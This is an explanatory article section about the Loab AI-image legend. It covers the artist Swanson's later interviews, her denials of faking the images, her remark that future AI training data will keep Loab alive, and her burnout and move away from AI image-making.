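Loab is much easier to describe if the pictures and the story are treated separately. The pictures are AI-generated works that Swanson selected. The story is a creepypasta about them that is partly true, though how much is uncertain. It became a legend when other people began telling their own versions. Crungus is simpler because Kelly claimed so little, and describing what Craiyon did doesn't require trusting him.

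### Swanson after Loab

By the time of Waite's article, Swanson had stopped treating Loab as a ghost, but she did not expect Loab to disappear. She said future AIs would learn from the shared pictures, so "if we want to get rid of her, it's already too late". If she is right, attention will strengthen Loab, as in the tulpa story, but for the ordinary reason that it produces training data.

People continued to accuse her of faking Loab. In an AFP interview that the Taipei Times printed in January 2024, she denied inventing Loab or altering her by hand. PetaPixel reports that she took such claims as a compliment, because "it meant people were interacting with it". Her response suggests that she was mainly interested in telling a story, rather than in having other people check a technical finding.

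By then she had given up making pictures with AI and was writing a screenplay. She told AFP that making the pictures was "very frustrating and very limiting", but also addictive because it was hard to stop pushing the button for another result. She had become obsessed with Loab and burned out. She quoted the video artist Nam June Paik: "I use technology in order to hate it properly."

AFP interviewed her in Hamburg in late December 2023. By then she had not worked with Loab for more than a year, so she must have stopped within four months of posting the thread. Other people have been telling the story without her since.
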